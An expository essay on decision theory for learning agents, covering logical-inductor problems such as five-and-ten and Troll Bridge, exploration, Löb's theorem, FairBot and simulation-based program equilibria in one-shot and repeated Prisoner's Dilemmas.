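An agent that learns similarity by keeping whichever function predicts best can wrongly refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Let the acts be policies, and suppose the agent has simulated the policy of paying in equally many even-digit and odd-digit cases. When the predictor asks for money, even-digit cases have similarity 1 and odd-digit cases have similarity σ. Each pair of one even-digit and one odd-digit case then adds 10,000σ − 100 to the score for paying. Refusing scores zero, so the agent pays only if σ is greater than 0.01. But an agent that knows the digit is even doesn't need odd-digit cases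 to predict what it will receive, so accurate prediction pushes σ to zero.

### Whether the agent's own reasoning must match

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It remembers four past games between various programs, one for each combination of moves. If it treats all games with the same payoff table as equally analogous, it counts all four. Defecting earned 5 and 1, an average of 3, and cooperating earned 3 and 0, an average of 1.5, so the agent defects. If it counts only games between identical programs, the two games in which the players made different moves are excluded. In the remaining games, cooperating earned 3 and defecting earned 1, so the agent cooperates.

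The forecast about the Dow is another case in which reasoning matters. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that it may have been accurate because other analysts were thinking of the same past attacks. If so, Pearl Harbor was a good precedent partly because many people treated it as one.

Case-based decision theory allows a problem's description to include how the players reason, but does not require it. Including the agent's own reasoning is circular, because that reasoning includes judging which cases are similar. To find the matching cases, the agent would need to know how it is about to reason, and perhaps what it is about to choose. Gilboa and colleagues avoid such circularity by not letting their theories predict the agent's own choice. This is reasonable for an investor whose choice has little effect on the market, but it leaves out the connection that matters when the agent plays against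 a copy. Requiring an exact match would also be too strict. An agent that has just finished a simulation knows something the simulated agent didn't, so the two reason from slightly different information.

A strict match also restricts which acts the agent can learn about. Suppose the agent counts only games between copies of itself as analogous, and has always defected in them. With an aspiration level of 0, defecting has a positive score because it yields 1 each time, while cooperating scores zero because it has no past cases, so the agent keeps defecting. With an aspiration level of 2, defecting scores below zero, so the agent and its copy both try cooperating, receive 3 each, and keep cooperating.

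## Why do agents learn wrong lessons about actions they rarely take?

An agent that uses a logical inductor can still get stuck on one action for lack of experience with the others. The inductor puts a price on the results of every action, including those the agent has never taken, but a false price disappears only if someone loses money on it, and nobody loses money on a bet about the results of an action the agent never takes.

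### The five-and-ten problem

An agent uses the conditional rule each day to choose between taking $5, which gives it a utility of 0.5, and taking $10, which gives it a utility of 1. Scott Garrabrant (2017) argued in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that such an agent can keep taking the $5 forever.

His example relies on conditional bets, which are void if their condition isn't met. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. To bet on φ given ψ when the conditional price is 20 cents, it buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.2 shares of ψ. By the definition of a conditional price, the sale covers the purchase, so the bet costs nothing up front. If ψ is false, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader gains 80 cents when φ is true and loses 20 cents when it isn't.

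Now suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets correctly that taking $5 leads to a utility of about 0.5, and incorrectly that taking $10 leads to a utility of about 0. No other trader can afford to push the prices back, so the agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate and its bets about the $10 are void, so it loses no money and can do the same the next day.

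In the comments, William_S suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum, so that the rich trader would lose its wealth. Sam Eisenstat, whose ideas lie behind much of this work, replied that this would not help, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes, whatever probability the market assigns to that action.

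Eisenstat also pointed out that this example is easy to solve. The problem's definition implies that taking $10 gives a utility of 1, so an inductor that respects simple logical relations between sentences and gives every proved sentence a probability of 1 would choose correctly. The example is a stand-in for harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action yields and has to generalize from experience.

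*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) argues that the example fails even with the standard algorithm for logical induction. That algorithm scales down a trader's orders according to how much the trader could still lose. Buying shares in a proved sentence can't lose money, so even a poor trader may place an enormous order for them. Once a proof appears that taking $10 yields $10, such an order outweighs the rich trader's bets. However, the post's author strongly suspects that one could steer any inductor to either amount by choosing the order in which proofs arrive. If so, the agent can still get stuck on the $5, but for a different reason from the one Garrabrant gave.

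It seems more natural to say that the agent in Garrabrant's example has a false belief than that it prefers the $5. It calculates with a utility function that ranks $10 higher, and it takes the $5 only because it expects the $10 to be worth nothing. If someone corrected that expectation, it would switch at once. According to a 2026 reading, however, the agent is not making a mistake. The order in which the algorithm lists its traders determines how much influence each one starts with, and this reading treats that order as a built-in preference. On this view, an agent that takes the $5 every day prefers the $5, and a utility function that ranks $10 higher doesn't describe it. To get an agent that takes the $10, one would reorder the traders. This reading does predict the agent's behaviour, and it is a useful reminder that two equally acceptable inductors can lead to opposite choices.

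### Exploration

The usual fix is exploration, which makes the agent occasionally take each action regardless of what it expects. In Garrabrant's version, before the agent compares expected utilities, it checks whether its own market gives "I take the $10" a probability below some small number ε. If so, it takes the $10. The same rule applies to the $5. The traders can't predict when this will happen, because any confident prediction that the agent won't take an action causes the agent to take it. With ε at 1%, the agent takes the $10 in at least about one round in a hundred. The rich trader then loses money on its false bets, and in the long run the agent takes the $10 in all but about 1% of rounds.

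Agents that choose by searching for proofs have a similar problem. Anything follows from a false supposition, so an agent that could prove it won't take the $10 could also prove that taking it would be a disaster, and reject the $10 for that reason. The corresponding fix is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take.

According to a comment under *Musings on Exploration* (2018), exploration can be useful even for a decision an agent faces only once, because an agent based on logical induction learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents. For example, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same choice, and see what happens when the smaller agent explores. The post's author replied that the larger agent would still explore no less often.

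Exploration is dangerous when a mistake can be permanent. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that never stops exploring will eventually take such an action if one is available.

The post also explains that a little exploration gives poor estimates. Conditional prices are calculated by dividing by the probability of the action, which is small when the agent rarely takes it. If the agent takes the action 1% of the time and the market misprices "I take this action and it goes well" by a tenth of a cent, the conditional price is off by ten cents. The post favors agents that explore only when they judge the information to be worth the risk, which raises the question of what such an agent is guaranteed to learn.

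### When exploration gives the wrong answer

Exploration can mislead an agent even when it is harmless and plentiful. An agent that explores may take an action because it expects the best result from it, or because its exploration rule selected it. Other agents can predict the first kind of choice but not the second. If the result depends on what others predict, the results of one kind of choice are a poor guide to the results of the other.

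Garrabrant illustrates this by changing the utility function. The agent still takes 5 or 10, but its utility is now the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability the market assigned to the agent taking 5. (He divides the total by 1,000 to keep it between 0 and 1.) This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. Suppose the agent explores 1% of the time.

| What the agent usually does | Predicted probability of taking 5 | Utility if it takes 5 | Utility if it takes 10 |
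|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 | 99% | 104 | 109 |
| Takes each equally often | 50% | 55 | 60 |
| Takes 10 | 1% | 6 | 11 |

An agent that usually takes 5 gets 104 in a normal round. In the rare rounds when it explores, it takes 10 and gets 109. It concludes that 10 is better by 5 and begins to take 10 more often. The market's predicted probability that the agent will take 5 then falls, and both payoffs fall with it. But 10 remains better by 5 whatever the predicted probability, so the agent's experience gives it no reason to go back to taking 5. It ends up taking 10 in nearly every round and getting 11.

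The agent has correctly measured that taking 10 adds 5 when the prediction is held fixed, and a causal decision theorist would say that this is the only comparison that matters. But the agent is choosing what it will usually do, not whether to make a single surprising departure from its habits. Changing from usually taking 5 to usually taking 10 gains it 5 but loses it 98 through the change in the prediction. Exploration can't reveal that loss, because the market doesn't predict when the agent will explore.

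The agent goes wrong when the predictor is about as capable as it is. A stronger predictor would remove the difficulty. Garrabrant notes that if the predictor can tell when the agent is about to explore, the agent gets the reward for being predicted to take 5 only when it actually takes 5. Taking 5 while exploring then earns 105 and taking 10 earns only 10, so the agent gets accurate information about both actions.

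He applies the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose the agent initially cooperates 99% of the time, and the opponent cooperates with the probability it assigns to the agent cooperating. The opponent doesn't know which rounds are exploratory, so it cooperates just as often in those rounds. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperation yields 3 × 0.99 = 2.97 on average and defection yields 5 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 4.96, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, until the agent earns only about 1 per round. Throughout the decline, the agent treats the opponent's increasing defection as unrelated to its own moves.

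The conditional rule still favours cooperating with an exact copy, but only if the copy explores in the same rounds. Whenever the agent defects to explore, the copy then defects too, and the agent gets a payoff of 1.

### Troll Bridge

In these examples the agent draws the wrong conclusion from experience, but in Troll Bridge it may disregard years of good experience because of a proof. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) presents the problem and credits the ideas mainly to Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying on its own side. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule, and the agent then gets 0.

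An agent that starts out thinking the bridge is dangerous will never learn otherwise, because it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time it does. This failure comes from unlucky initial beliefs. An agent that started out thinking the bridge was safer would cross and receive a payoff of 10, but Demski claims that it would eventually stop crossing too.

His argument depends on Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. According to the theorem, if the theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove this conditional for every sentence φ, only for the sentences it can prove anyway.

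To see why, let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then φ is true". Suppose L is provable. The theory can then prove that L is provable, and combining this with L itself, it can prove φ. We assumed that the theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", so φ is true. So if L is provable, φ is true. This is exactly what L says, so we have proved L, and φ follows. Every step can be carried out inside the theory.

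Demski's argument is about an agent that chooses a whole policy after a short computation, but it has the same form for the exploring agent described above. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses in this round, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that the agent has found a proof of C before it has to decide.
2. Suppose also that it crosses.
3. It must be crossing either because crossing has the higher expected utility or because it is exploring.
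4. The agent has proved C, and in a late enough round its probabilities respect such proofs. It therefore expects about 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so crossing doesn't have the higher expected utility.
5. The agent must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, it gets 0, which is C. So if the agent has a proof of C, then C is true.
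7. The agent can follow all of this reasoning, so it proves "if C is provable, then C is true".
8. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.
9. It now expects 0 from crossing, and from then on it stays on its own side except when it explores.

The argument needs no evidence that the bridge is unsafe. The proof supposed in line 1 would make the agent refuse to cross except when exploring, and that would make the proof correct. Once the agent stops crossing deliberately, C is true, because all its remaining crossings are exploratory. C is misleading only about what would happen if the agent crossed deliberately.

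A later post, *Troll Bridge*, describes how an agent based on logical induction could cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is fine, and then one day find the proof and never deliberately cross again. The post also shows that the agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion. If staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10, it refuses even when the explosion would cost it only a millionth of a unit. The agent is certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it gives no weight to the 10 it would get for crossing safely.

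Readers of that post disagreed about whether the reasoning is mad. One restated the problem for an agent that acts only on proofs, where the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Such an agent can't prove that its logic is consistent, so perhaps it is right to stay away. Demski accepted that refusing to cross makes sense in that case, but not the agent's certainty. He objected more strongly to the version with probabilities, because an agent that can weigh risks should be able to take the gamble of crossing.

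He compared it to chess. Suppose a player could sacrifice her queen to force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that she should therefore leave the queen where it is. In the discussion, Demski conceded that a player can sensibly treat a strange move as a sign that she is playing badly that day. But he objects to calling a move bad solely because she would have to be playing badly to make it.

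*Musings on Exploration* objects that the problem is unfair because an agent learns what its actions cause by trying them, and the troll punishes it for experimenting. One can design a similar troll for almost any learner with a separate rule for exploring. People might do no better if a troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual". This objection is a good one when the agent fails only because its early experiments went badly. It doesn't answer Demski's argument, in which the agent begins with favourable beliefs, has a record of safe crossings, and would keep getting 10 if it ignored the proof.

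### Is the proof sound?

Demski said he had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. Christiano thought one had to be very careful about Löb's theorem and the phrase "sufficiently large", which covers the late rounds in line 4. He proposed testing the argument by working out what happens when a trader with 90% of the initial wealth tries hard to make the agent cross.

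Demski replied that the answer depends on how the inductor treats proofs. In some versions, the price of a sentence jumps to 100% as soon as a proof appears. A proof that crossing is bad would then bankrupt the trader immediately, as line 4 requires. He would have been surprised if the standard version, where prices merely approach 100% quickly, gave a very different result, but he could see how the difference might block the proof.

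Limited computing time doesn't by itself protect the agent from this argument. The usual form of Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with bounded resources. However, a comment under *Musings on Exploration* credits Eisenstat with the observation that the theorem fails if one replaces "is provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95". The argument therefore applies only if the agent responds to actual proofs, and responds strongly enough.

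*Passing Troll Bridge* took up Christiano's test and concluded that an inductor whose prices jump to 100% probably does refuse to cross. The standard algorithm appears to allow the same failure, because of the loophole that undermined the five-and-ten example. If a proof of C appeared, a small trader could place an unlimited riskless order for shares in C and overwhelm the rich trader whose trades favored crossing. The appearance of a proof would therefore change what the agent does, as line 4 requires.

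The post then closes the loophole by capping the number of shares a trader can trade, in proportion to its budget. In its version of the problem, crossing safely is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0. A wealthy trader, the "enforcer", buys conditional shares in a successful crossing whenever their price drops below 51 cents, and will spend its whole budget if needed by the time the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, the expected value of crossing stays above 0.5 and the agent crosses. To bet against the enforcer, other traders must sell shares for at most 51 cents that pay a dollar except in the rare rounds when the agent explores. They therefore lose money on average, and if the enforcer starts out rich enough, they should almost never catch up with it. Even a proof of C would not immediately stop the agent from crossing, so line 4 fails and the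 agent cannot derive C.

This result assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner or more often than news of safe crossings. The author didn't prove that the opponents never catch up, though the claim resembles known results about gamblers who play at unfavourable odds. The modified market also isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that increased its bets fast enough could exploit it, but the author maintains that all the useful theorems about logical inductors still hold. The author calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects the right solution not to use exploration at all. Even so, the result gives good reason to doubt that every capable reasoner must fail at the bridge. Refusal seems to follow from a particular way of reacting to proofs, which Demski's sketch assumes.

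In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski acknowledges that an agent can block the argument by not fully accepting what it has proved, but he finds this unprincipled. By every ordinary standard for beliefs, the agent should accept its proofs, and an agent that improved its beliefs in this way would start making worse decisions.

Demski would rather change how the agent evaluates actions. Under the conditional rule, the agent treats "I cross" as information and works out what else would then be likely. Demski suggests giving it a separate estimate of what would happen if it crossed, not calculated from its conditional probabilities. Suppose both estimates start at 10. If the agent had a proof of C, its conditional estimate would drop to 0, but the separate estimate could stay at 10, and the agent would cross anyway and get 10. The proof of C would then not make C true, so line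 6 fails. The agent therefore never finds such a proof, and both estimates stay at 10.

Demski wants the two estimates to agree in reality because he argues that one can construct a Dutch book against any agent for which they differ. It is hard to find rules that make the estimates agree through learning but still let them differ in a hypothetical case like this one. If the rules are too strict, a proof of C lowers both estimates and the agent refuses to cross, but if they are too loose, the separate estimate can be almost anything. Demski had not found suitable rules when he wrote the post.

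## In what sense is a one-shot game a repeated game?

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can give its opponent a reason to cooperate. The best-known way is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A single game has no previous move to copy and no later round in which to reward or punish. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) argues that players who predict each other by reasoning can still use such strategies, because the games they work out in their heads serve as the earlier rounds.

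### Logical time

Logical time is an informal ordering in which one computation is later than another if it depends on the other's result. For example, a chess player considers moving her bishop, works out that she would then lose within a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game depends on how the imagined game ended, so it is logically later, even though the imagined game was never played on a board.

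Demski offers the idea as an aid to intuition, warns readers not to take it too seriously, and has no interest in defining it formally. A rough model lists theorems in order of proof length and treats each theorem's place in the list as its time. But a predictor with stronger axioms may have a short proof of what an agent will do. By the agent's own weaker axioms, the prediction then comes first, and nothing the agent does can affect it. Yet agents that act as if they controlled the prediction do better.

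A one-shot game is like a repeated game if the agent can learn from similar games small enough to work out, including the same game between the same players with less time to think. The agent's move in the real game then depends on what happened in the smaller ones, just as a move in a repeated game can depend on earlier rounds. For example, the agent can cooperate if the opponent cooperated when it had less time to think, and defect if it didn't.

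Suppose that players with n seconds to think can work out how versions of themselves with n − 1 seconds would play, and that with no time at all they cooperate by default. If each player copies the move the other would make with one second less, both cooperate at one second, at two seconds, and so on up to the real game at 60 seconds. If one player would defect at 30 seconds, the other would defect at 31.

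However, nothing comes after the real game. An opponent that cooperates up to 59 seconds and defects at 60 gets a payoff of 5, and there is no 61-second version in which the other player could retaliate. A player who foresees this will defect at 60 seconds too, which removes the reason to cooperate at 59, and so on down to the start. Cooperation fails in the same way in ordinary repeated games with a known last round. The argument works only if a player can't tell whether it is in the real game or in a version that somebody else is imagining. Demski's post doesn't address this problem, but exact models of games between computer programs can avoid it.

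In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move, and the players get the resulting payoffs once. The simplest cooperative program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. But this equilibrium is fragile. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would make both defect. Judging the opponent by its behaviour would be better. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, but two programs that do this will run each other forever.

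### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) has programs prove things about their opponent instead of running it. Its FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots avoid the loop and cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which is also behind the refusal to cross at Troll Bridge. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's design guarantees that if φ is provable, then φ is true. This conditional is provable, so by Löb's theorem φ is provable, and both programs cooperate.

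In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (UDT is updateless decision theory), Demski observes that the standard method for computing such outcomes looks like a repeated game. The method proceeds in rounds, and a claim counts as provable in one round if it was true in every earlier round. Round 1 has no earlier rounds, so every claim counts as provable. Eventually the moves stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the programs actually make.

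FairBot therefore cooperates in round 1, continues until the opponent's first defection, and defects forever after that. Game theorists call this strategy Grim Trigger. The table shows how FairBot and two variants from *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* each do against themselves and against a program that always defects. RaifBot defects if it can prove that the opponent will defect, and ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Otherwise, both cooperate.

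| Programs | Round 1 | Round 2 | All later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | both cooperate | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| FairBot and constant defector | FairBot cooperates, the other defects | both defect | both defect |
| RaifBot and RaifBot | both defect | both defect | both defect |
| ContrarianBot and ContrarianBot | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |

These rounds are steps in a calculation, and only the settled moves earn payoffs. In a real repeated game, a Grim Trigger player would get 0 in its first round against a constant defector, but FairBot loses nothing. The rounds also have no end, so an opponent can't cooperate until the last one and then defect. If the opponent ever starts defecting, FairBot's settled move is also to defect.

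Demski is less sure that the comparison extends to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent reacts to overall statistics about similar cases, whereas Grim Trigger can react to one particular round.

FairBot as defined is not quite a program, because no procedure can always determine whether a proof exists. A FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a given length can be run, and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such FairBots still cooperate with each other if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved. In practice, it may also be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent's moves if the opponent is a large neural network.

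### Copying a simulated opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a program that can simulate its opponent without an endless loop. It cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. With ε at 10%, the average chain has ten runs. The last run cooperates and every earlier one copies the next, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, because it starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's move from the previous "round".

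The comparison is exact enough to give the same numbers. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. It receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so q is the same in both, and Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0), the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

An opponent that always cooperates gets 3. If it defects in a small fraction of games, it gains 2 in each of them by getting 5 instead. But the program copies a defection with probability 1 − ε, and each copied defection lowers the opponent's payoff by 3. Occasional defection therefore doesn't raise its payoff if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, or equivalently if ε is at most 1/3. More frequent defection doesn't help either, because the opponent's payoff is a downward-curving function of q, its probability of defecting. With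 ε at 10%, a constant defector gets only 1.4. With ε at 50%, an opponent that defects half the time gets 3.125, slightly more than it would get by cooperating.

In a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and then 3. Defecting once gains nothing if 3 + 3(1 − ε) is at least 5, so again ε must be at most 1/3. Constant defection is easier to deter, because in both settings it yields an average of 1 + 4ε, which exceeds the 3 from cooperating only if ε is above 1/2.

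*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, so defection gains only 1 and ε can be as high as 2/3. The note also shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other. His program either copies FairBot or cooperates anyway, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. If it is provable that his program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so his program does too. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that his program cooperates, so both programs cooperate. This corresponds to tit-for-tat playing Grim Trigger in a repeated game, where both keep cooperating because neither defects first.

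The random cooperation can lead some other programs to defect against Oesterheld's program. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with it and would probably defect against a program that always defects. If ε is 10%, Oesterheld's program defects against a constant defector with a probability of only 90%, so a PrudentBot that requires 95% defects against it.

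Oesterheld's program looks back only one round and works best with two players. With three, each run would have to simulate two others, starting 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average exceeds one, and the simulations may multiply forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always solve the problem. In its example, each of three players gets 6 if all cooperate, but player 2 can get 11 by defecting. Player 1 can punish player 2 by taking away 3, but player 2 still gets 8, and falls below 6 only if player 3 defects as well. Player 3 can also be tempted to defect first. So if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3 for something in a deeper simulation.

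To solve this, Cooper and colleagues give the programs a longer history. All programs receive the same random list of numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.07. Two numbers come before 0.07, so each program is in round three. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list starting at 0.07, which puts them in round one, and then on the list starting at 0.35, which puts them in round two. It can then apply any repeated-game strategy to this two-round history.

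A program can't tell whether someone has removed numbers from the front of its list, so it doesn't know whether it is the real player or a simulation. Demski's argument lacked this uncertainty. The players are like people whose repeated game ends with probability ε after each round, so none of them can plan to defect only in the last round.

Cooper and colleagues prove that with a shared random list, these programs can achieve almost everything that programs comparing source code can. Without one, they achieve a wider range of outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, but neither they nor any other program that works by simulation can achieve the full range. The exception is games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the three-player example. Which outcomes simulation can support in general remains open.

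### Programs stopped at a random time

Kosoy proposed a program game in which computing time serves as the rounds. Both programs receive each other's code and run at once, and each must always display a move. At every step, there is a fixed chance that the game stops, and the moves displayed at that point are the ones that count. Kosoy's version of tit-for-tat starts by displaying "cooperate" and simulates the other program. Once the simulation produces answers, tit-for-tat displays those instead. She notes that this is an equilibrium if the chance of stopping is low enough.

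For example, suppose the copy always lags ten steps behind and the chance of stopping is 1% per step. A constant defector faces a cooperator for the first ten steps, and the chance that the game stops before then is about 9.6%. Its average payoff is 5 × 0.096 + 1 × 0.904, or about 1.38, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating. To deter every pattern of defection, the probability that the game outlasts the lag must be at least 2/3, the same bound as before. At 1% per step, this permits a lag of up to 40 steps. With a longer lag, an opponent can gain by defecting some of the time, because the game is too likely to end before the punishment begins. Constant defection beats cooperation only when the lag is at least 69 steps, because the game is then more likely than not to end first.

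### The folk theorem and the choice of equilibrium

Repetition makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes described by the folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when the others do their best to keep its payoff down. According to the theorem, if a repeated game is likely enough to continue, any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minimax payoff results from some equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the theorem for program games, using programs that compare source code.

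In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 3.8 and the second gets 1.8. The second accepts this because the first player's program always defects against anyone who submits a different program. The first player could cooperate in only one game in three, leaving the other with exactly 1. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

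Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of these the players will reach. RaifBot shows how easily they can reach a bad one. It differs from FairBot only in which move it tries to prove, and it defects against itself forever. Each program's prediction is self-fulfilling, and the logic doesn't favour the better outcome. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* suggests giving a proof-searching program a ranked list of outcomes, so that it looks for the best self-fulfilling prediction first. This would help two players with the same preferences, but the player who gets 3.8 in Oesterheld's example and the one who gets 1.8 would write different lists.

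Demski describes the result as turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, where two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but each would rather hunt hares if the other won't join. Suppose each player must choose between Oesterheld's program, with ε at 10%, and constant defection. If both choose the program, each gets 3, and if both choose defection, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose defection gets 1.4 and the other gets 0.9. Each player does best by matching the other, and should choose the program if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than 1 in 17, or about 6%.

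That is a low bar, so choosing between these two programs isn't hard. Coordination is harder when there are many ways to divide the gains from cooperation. If one player insists on cooperating 60% of the time and the other insists on equal terms, both may carry out their punishments and get 1. A comment on Demski's post concludes more generally that no strategy is best against everyone when a game has several equilibria, because players may aim for different ones. Demski adds that the usual definition of equilibrium assumes the players somehow know which one they are in, which is doubtful if there are many.

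Demski argues that agents can't learn the best strategy for a repeated game by playing the whole game many times, because a series of repeated games is just a longer repeated game. Erasing the opponent's memory between repeated games wouldn't fully separate them, because the agent would still remember the earlier ones, and if it erased its own memory too, it would learn nothing. A commenter proposed that an agent could imagine many starting hunches for itself and its opponent, play them all out, and adopt the most successful, much as someone might adopt tit-for-tat after seeing it win tournaments. But a tournament's winner depends on who enters, so the agent would still have to decide which opponents to imagine.

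### Teaching and learning

Researchers have often studied repeated play for a different purpose, to find out whether learners eventually reach an equilibrium of the one-shot game. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) argues that this goal is poorly motivated, because agents who actually meet repeatedly can take advantage of the repetition. The paper illustrates this with the following game, in which the row player's payoff comes first.

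| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Whatever the column player does, the row player gets 1 more by choosing Down. But if it keeps choosing Down, an attentive opponent will learn to choose Left, and the row player will get 2 each time. If it keeps choosing Up, the opponent will learn to choose Right, and the row player will get 3. By repeatedly making what looks like the worse move, the row player teaches the opponent to choose Right, which benefits both. Shoham and colleagues conclude that one can't separate learning from teaching, because every move an agent makes while learning also teaches the other player.

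The popular no-regret standard for learners doesn't account for how opponents react to the agent's moves. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed action would have earned more on average against the moves its opponents actually made. Suppose an agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for 100 rounds and earns 300. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the agent's regret is 200. But if the agent had defected throughout, the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first round, and the agent would have earned 5 in that round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Shoham and colleagues note that a no-regret standard leads to constant defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

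One of Demski's readers asked why an agent couldn't avoid these complications by learning the one-shot game through repeated play without memory. The agent would adjust its estimates after each game, but its strategy for any one game couldn't refer to earlier ones. Demski doubted that the distinction is principled, because the learning method still depends on earlier games. In Chicken, a learning method could check whether going straight teaches the other driver to swerve, and keep going straight if it does. The agent would then be bullying its opponent over many games, even though no individual strategy referred to the past. Another reader thought the proposal was partly right, since an agent can work out an opponent's behaviour and deliberately ignore part of what it finds. But players could limit their memories in many ways, and the result might no longer be a well-defined repeated game.

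### What simple logical-induction agents do

Demski claims that agents using the simple conditional rule with a logical inductor learn to predict each other well from similar agents in similar situations, and end up playing roughly a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks a pair of moves at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. In Chicken, a mediator could toss a fair coin to decide who goes straight and who swerves, which would give each driver 0 on average. Without the mediator, each driver gets −0.1 on average in the equilibrium where both independently go straight 10% of the time.

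A mediator can't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. On Demski's account, agents therefore still get a payoff of 1 each, however many similar games they have learned from.

He attributes this to what each agent values. Agents with more time to think will learn from what an agent with 60 seconds does, so by cooperating it could help make cooperation normal in the history they learn from. But it and every earlier version consider only the payoff from their own decision, so each defects and leaves the next a history of defection. The agents would do better even in their present decisions if all of them cared about the effect on later ones. Demski doesn't prove the convergence claim in this post, so it is less certain than the theorems about program games. But Shoham and colleagues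 report a similar result for regret matching, a no-regret method whose long-run frequencies of play also converge to correlated equilibria.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion for agents whose hypotheses cover whole universes, including the agent's own future actions. Such an agent can notice that another player resembles it and treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, without reading the copy's source code or punishing anyone in an imagined later round.

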